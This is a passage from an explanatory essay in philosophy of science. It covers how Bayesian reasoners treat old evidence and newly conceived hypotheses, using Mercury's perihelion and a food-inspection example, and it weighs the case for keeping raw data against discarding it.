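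If she has kept her original prior and a diary of the evidence, she only has to delete the witness's statement. The diary grows over time, but Skyrms argues that it takes no more storage than the other methods, and he shortens it with sufficient statistics where they exist.

For coin flips, this shorthand works well for changing the prior or deleting a flip that she knows was a head. But HHHHHTTTTT and HHTHTTHTTH both become the pair (10, 5), so she can't use it to find out whether the flips depend on each other. Of the three memories, only the full diary helps with a hypothesis she had never considered, because she can use it to calculate how probable the evidence would have been if the hypothesis were true. Tait's method has no old probability for such a hypothesis, and the second method has no record of one.

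### Crediting a new theory with old evidence

In November 1915, Einstein found that general relativity explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, but physicists still took it as strong support for the new theory.

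The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians can't explain this. If E is already known, P(E) is 1, and so is P(E | T) for any theory T. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T | E) = P(T) × 1 ÷ 1 = P(T)

so old evidence can never support a new theory. This is the problem of old evidence.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber separates two versions of the problem of old evidence. The historical one concerns why Einstein became more confident in general relativity in 1915. The other concerns students today, who already know about both Mercury's orbit and the theory. Their confidence no longer changes, but we still want to say that the orbit is evidence for the theory.

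For the historical version, Garber answers that Einstein learned that his theory implied the known advance. Bayesians usually assume that a rational person already knows every logical truth, and Garber wants to drop this assumption. Not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. His answer also explains why a theory sometimes gets no credit for old evidence. If someone constructs a theory specifically to account for E, and knows from the start that it does, they cannot later learn that it implies E.

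The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to this approach. Bas van Fraassen argued that it contradicts itself, because it allows uncertainty about logic while relying on laws of probability that seem to forbid it. John Earman gave the example of a physics student who hears that relativity implies Mercury's advance before she hears anything else about the theory. She was never uncertain of the implication, so she can't have conditionalized on it, but she is right to become less confident in Newton's theory.

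Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, makes a more basic objection. Physicists, including Einstein, said that Mercury's motion itself confirmed general relativity, and on Garber's account they were wrong. Discovering that the theory implied this motion may have made them more confident in the theory without being the evidence for it.

Howson uses the likelihoods instead. The unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion was about 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. Einstein's theory predicted 43, and the older theory predicted none. If we treat the 5 seconds as the standard deviation of a normal error, Einstein's prediction was off by 0.4 standard deviations and the older one by nine, so the likelihood ratio is more than 10¹⁷. That number shouldn't be taken literally, since real errors are rarely exactly normal, but it shows that the exact prior hardly matters, because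 even a prior of one in a million would leave relativity far ahead.

On this view, P(E | T) is the probability that the theory gives to the evidence, and it doesn't become 1 when somebody learns E. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) agrees that there was never a real problem, and uses the example of John, who has won a lottery. If the lottery is fair and has a million tickets, the probability that John wins with one ticket is one in a million, even after he has won. The astronomer William Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says that Glymour made an elementary error.

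This seems right as a way to measure evidence, but it creates a problem for anyone who thinks of probabilities as a person's current degrees of belief, because that person is already certain of E. She could ask what she would have believed without E, which Garber considers a promising answer for today's students. But Howson points out that old evidence may be too closely connected to everything else she knows to separate from it. For example, astronomers made later observations because of the anomaly, and it is hard to say what they would have known without it. Howson also argues that pretending not to know E is inconsistent with treating probabilities as actual beliefs, so he prefers an objective interpretation, in which a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and some stated information.

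Eva and Hartmann's *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2019) offers another explanation, in which a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that only it can account for the known evidence.

To apply Howson's answer, we have to know what the astronomers observed. Someone who had fitted the older theory to the planets and kept only a posterior for their masses and orbits would have had no record of the discrepancy to compare with Einstein's 43 arcseconds.

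### A hypothesis nobody had considered

A further problem arises if the theory is new to the reasoner. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, describes Bayesian learning as eliminating possibilities while preserving the relationships among those that remain, and this process does not add possibilities.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose a way to do so, using the example of a food inspector. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of containing salmonella if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. The inspector tests five dishes, and all five test strips turn positive. This has probability 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if she started from even odds, the odds are now 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. But 0.00032 is small too, and she begins to suspect that the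 strips were contaminated and would have turned positive on any dish.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach, she reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", without saying how much. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it the prior it should have had at the beginning, and updates it on the old evidence. The odds between the two original hypotheses stay the same. If all three explicit hypotheses get equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen with working strips. If contamination instead gets a prior of one in a thousand, the odds fall to about 6 to 1.

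For this calculation, she needs the test results as well as her posterior. Six positive strips and 14 negative ones would also have left the odds at about 3.2 million to 1 in favour of a careless kitchen, but the 14 negative results would be impossible if the strips turned positive on everything. The same posterior could therefore come from results that strongly support contamination or from results that rule it out.

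How she recorded the results also matters. If she wrote "five infected dishes" instead of "five positive strips", she had already assumed that the strips work. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that raw data should be "sacrosanct".

Howson objects that the inspector already knows the results when she chooses the prior, so she is making up a probability that she never had. He also objects that a subjective Bayesian must give known evidence a probability of 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that she sets the prior retroactively, but suggest that she can base it on objective information, such as how often strips are faulty. That is reasonable where such information exists, but there are no base rates for a theory like general relativity, and a scientist might choose a prior because she likes the result it gives.

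They also accept that her probabilities are now conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true. Earman thought this was not enough, because decisions seem to require unconditional probabilities. Some decision theorists reply that people always make decisions under simplifying assumptions.

Keeping the old odds fixed can also mislead the inspector. Those odds compare two hypotheses that both assume working strips, but she wanted to know about the kitchen. If contaminated strips are equally likely in either kind of kitchen, she can learn nothing about the kitchen from the results once she is nearly certain of contamination. With equal priors for the three hypotheses, her probability that the kitchen is careless falls from almost 1 to about 1/2.

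Reverse Bayesianism is a general form of the rule that preserves odds. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) argues that it gives wrong results in some cases and that no plausible restriction would fix it. According to Mahtani, we have to consider the attitudes people are already disposed to have towards propositions they have not yet thought of.

### The case for discarding the data

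If the model is right, keeping the data brings no benefit and may take a lot of computation and storage. Over a million observations, a reasoner who reanalyses everything after each one calculates about 500 billion likelihoods, while one who updates the latest posterior calculates a million. A device that has to react within milliseconds, or an instrument that produces more data than it can store, may be unable to keep everything. Some models have also passed so many tests, on so much data, that it would be strange to plan for their failure.

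People who keep a record may also be tempted to build hypotheses around it. The hypothesis that the coin was bound to land HHHHHTTTTT gives that record a probability of 1, so its Bayes factor against independent flips is 2,772. But people could build such a hypothesis around any of the 1,024 possible sequences. In Howson's extreme example, someone combines the exact result of 100 coin tosses with the claim that most of the moon is made of green cheese. The combination fits the tosses perfectly, and only its prior keeps it from having the highest posterior probability. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* warns that fitting a theory to old evidence can lead people to overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

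Anyone who has discarded the old data has to test a new hypothesis on new data, which avoids this temptation. Little is lost if new data are easy to collect. The food inspector, for example, could open another packet of strips and order five more dishes.

A record must also be reliable to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a traveller who reaches Shangri-La through the mountains, but knows that if she had come by sea, someone would have replaced her memories with memories of the mountains. Her memories are accurate, but she can't rely on them, because she would have them either way. A database that people have edited without leaving a trace has a similar defect.

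### The case for keeping the record

A reasoner who replaces her data with a summary, which she could have calculated later, cannot get the data back. She has to decide what to discard when she knows least about which models she will want to compare. A summary based on her old model also leaves out the anomalies that might lead her to a better one.

Many observations can't be repeated. Copernicus used records that astronomers had made over millennia. Howson reports that practically all physicists regard Mercury's orbit as the strongest early test of general relativity, ahead of others such as the bending of starlight by the sun. If astronomers had discarded their measurements in 1900 because Newton's theory had passed so many tests, they would have lost the evidence against it.

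Some Bayesians think the recorded data are more fundamental than the posterior. According to time-slice Bayesianism, what a person should believe now depends only on her current total evidence, not on what she believed before. A stored posterior is then just the result of an earlier calculation, which she should be ready to redo if she finds a mistake.

She doesn't have to discard the data to gain speed. She can use the latest posterior for everyday predictions and keep the record in an archive until she needs it. The remaining reason to discard the record is to save storage space, but for many problems it takes up little. A million coin flips, in order, take up 125 kilobytes.
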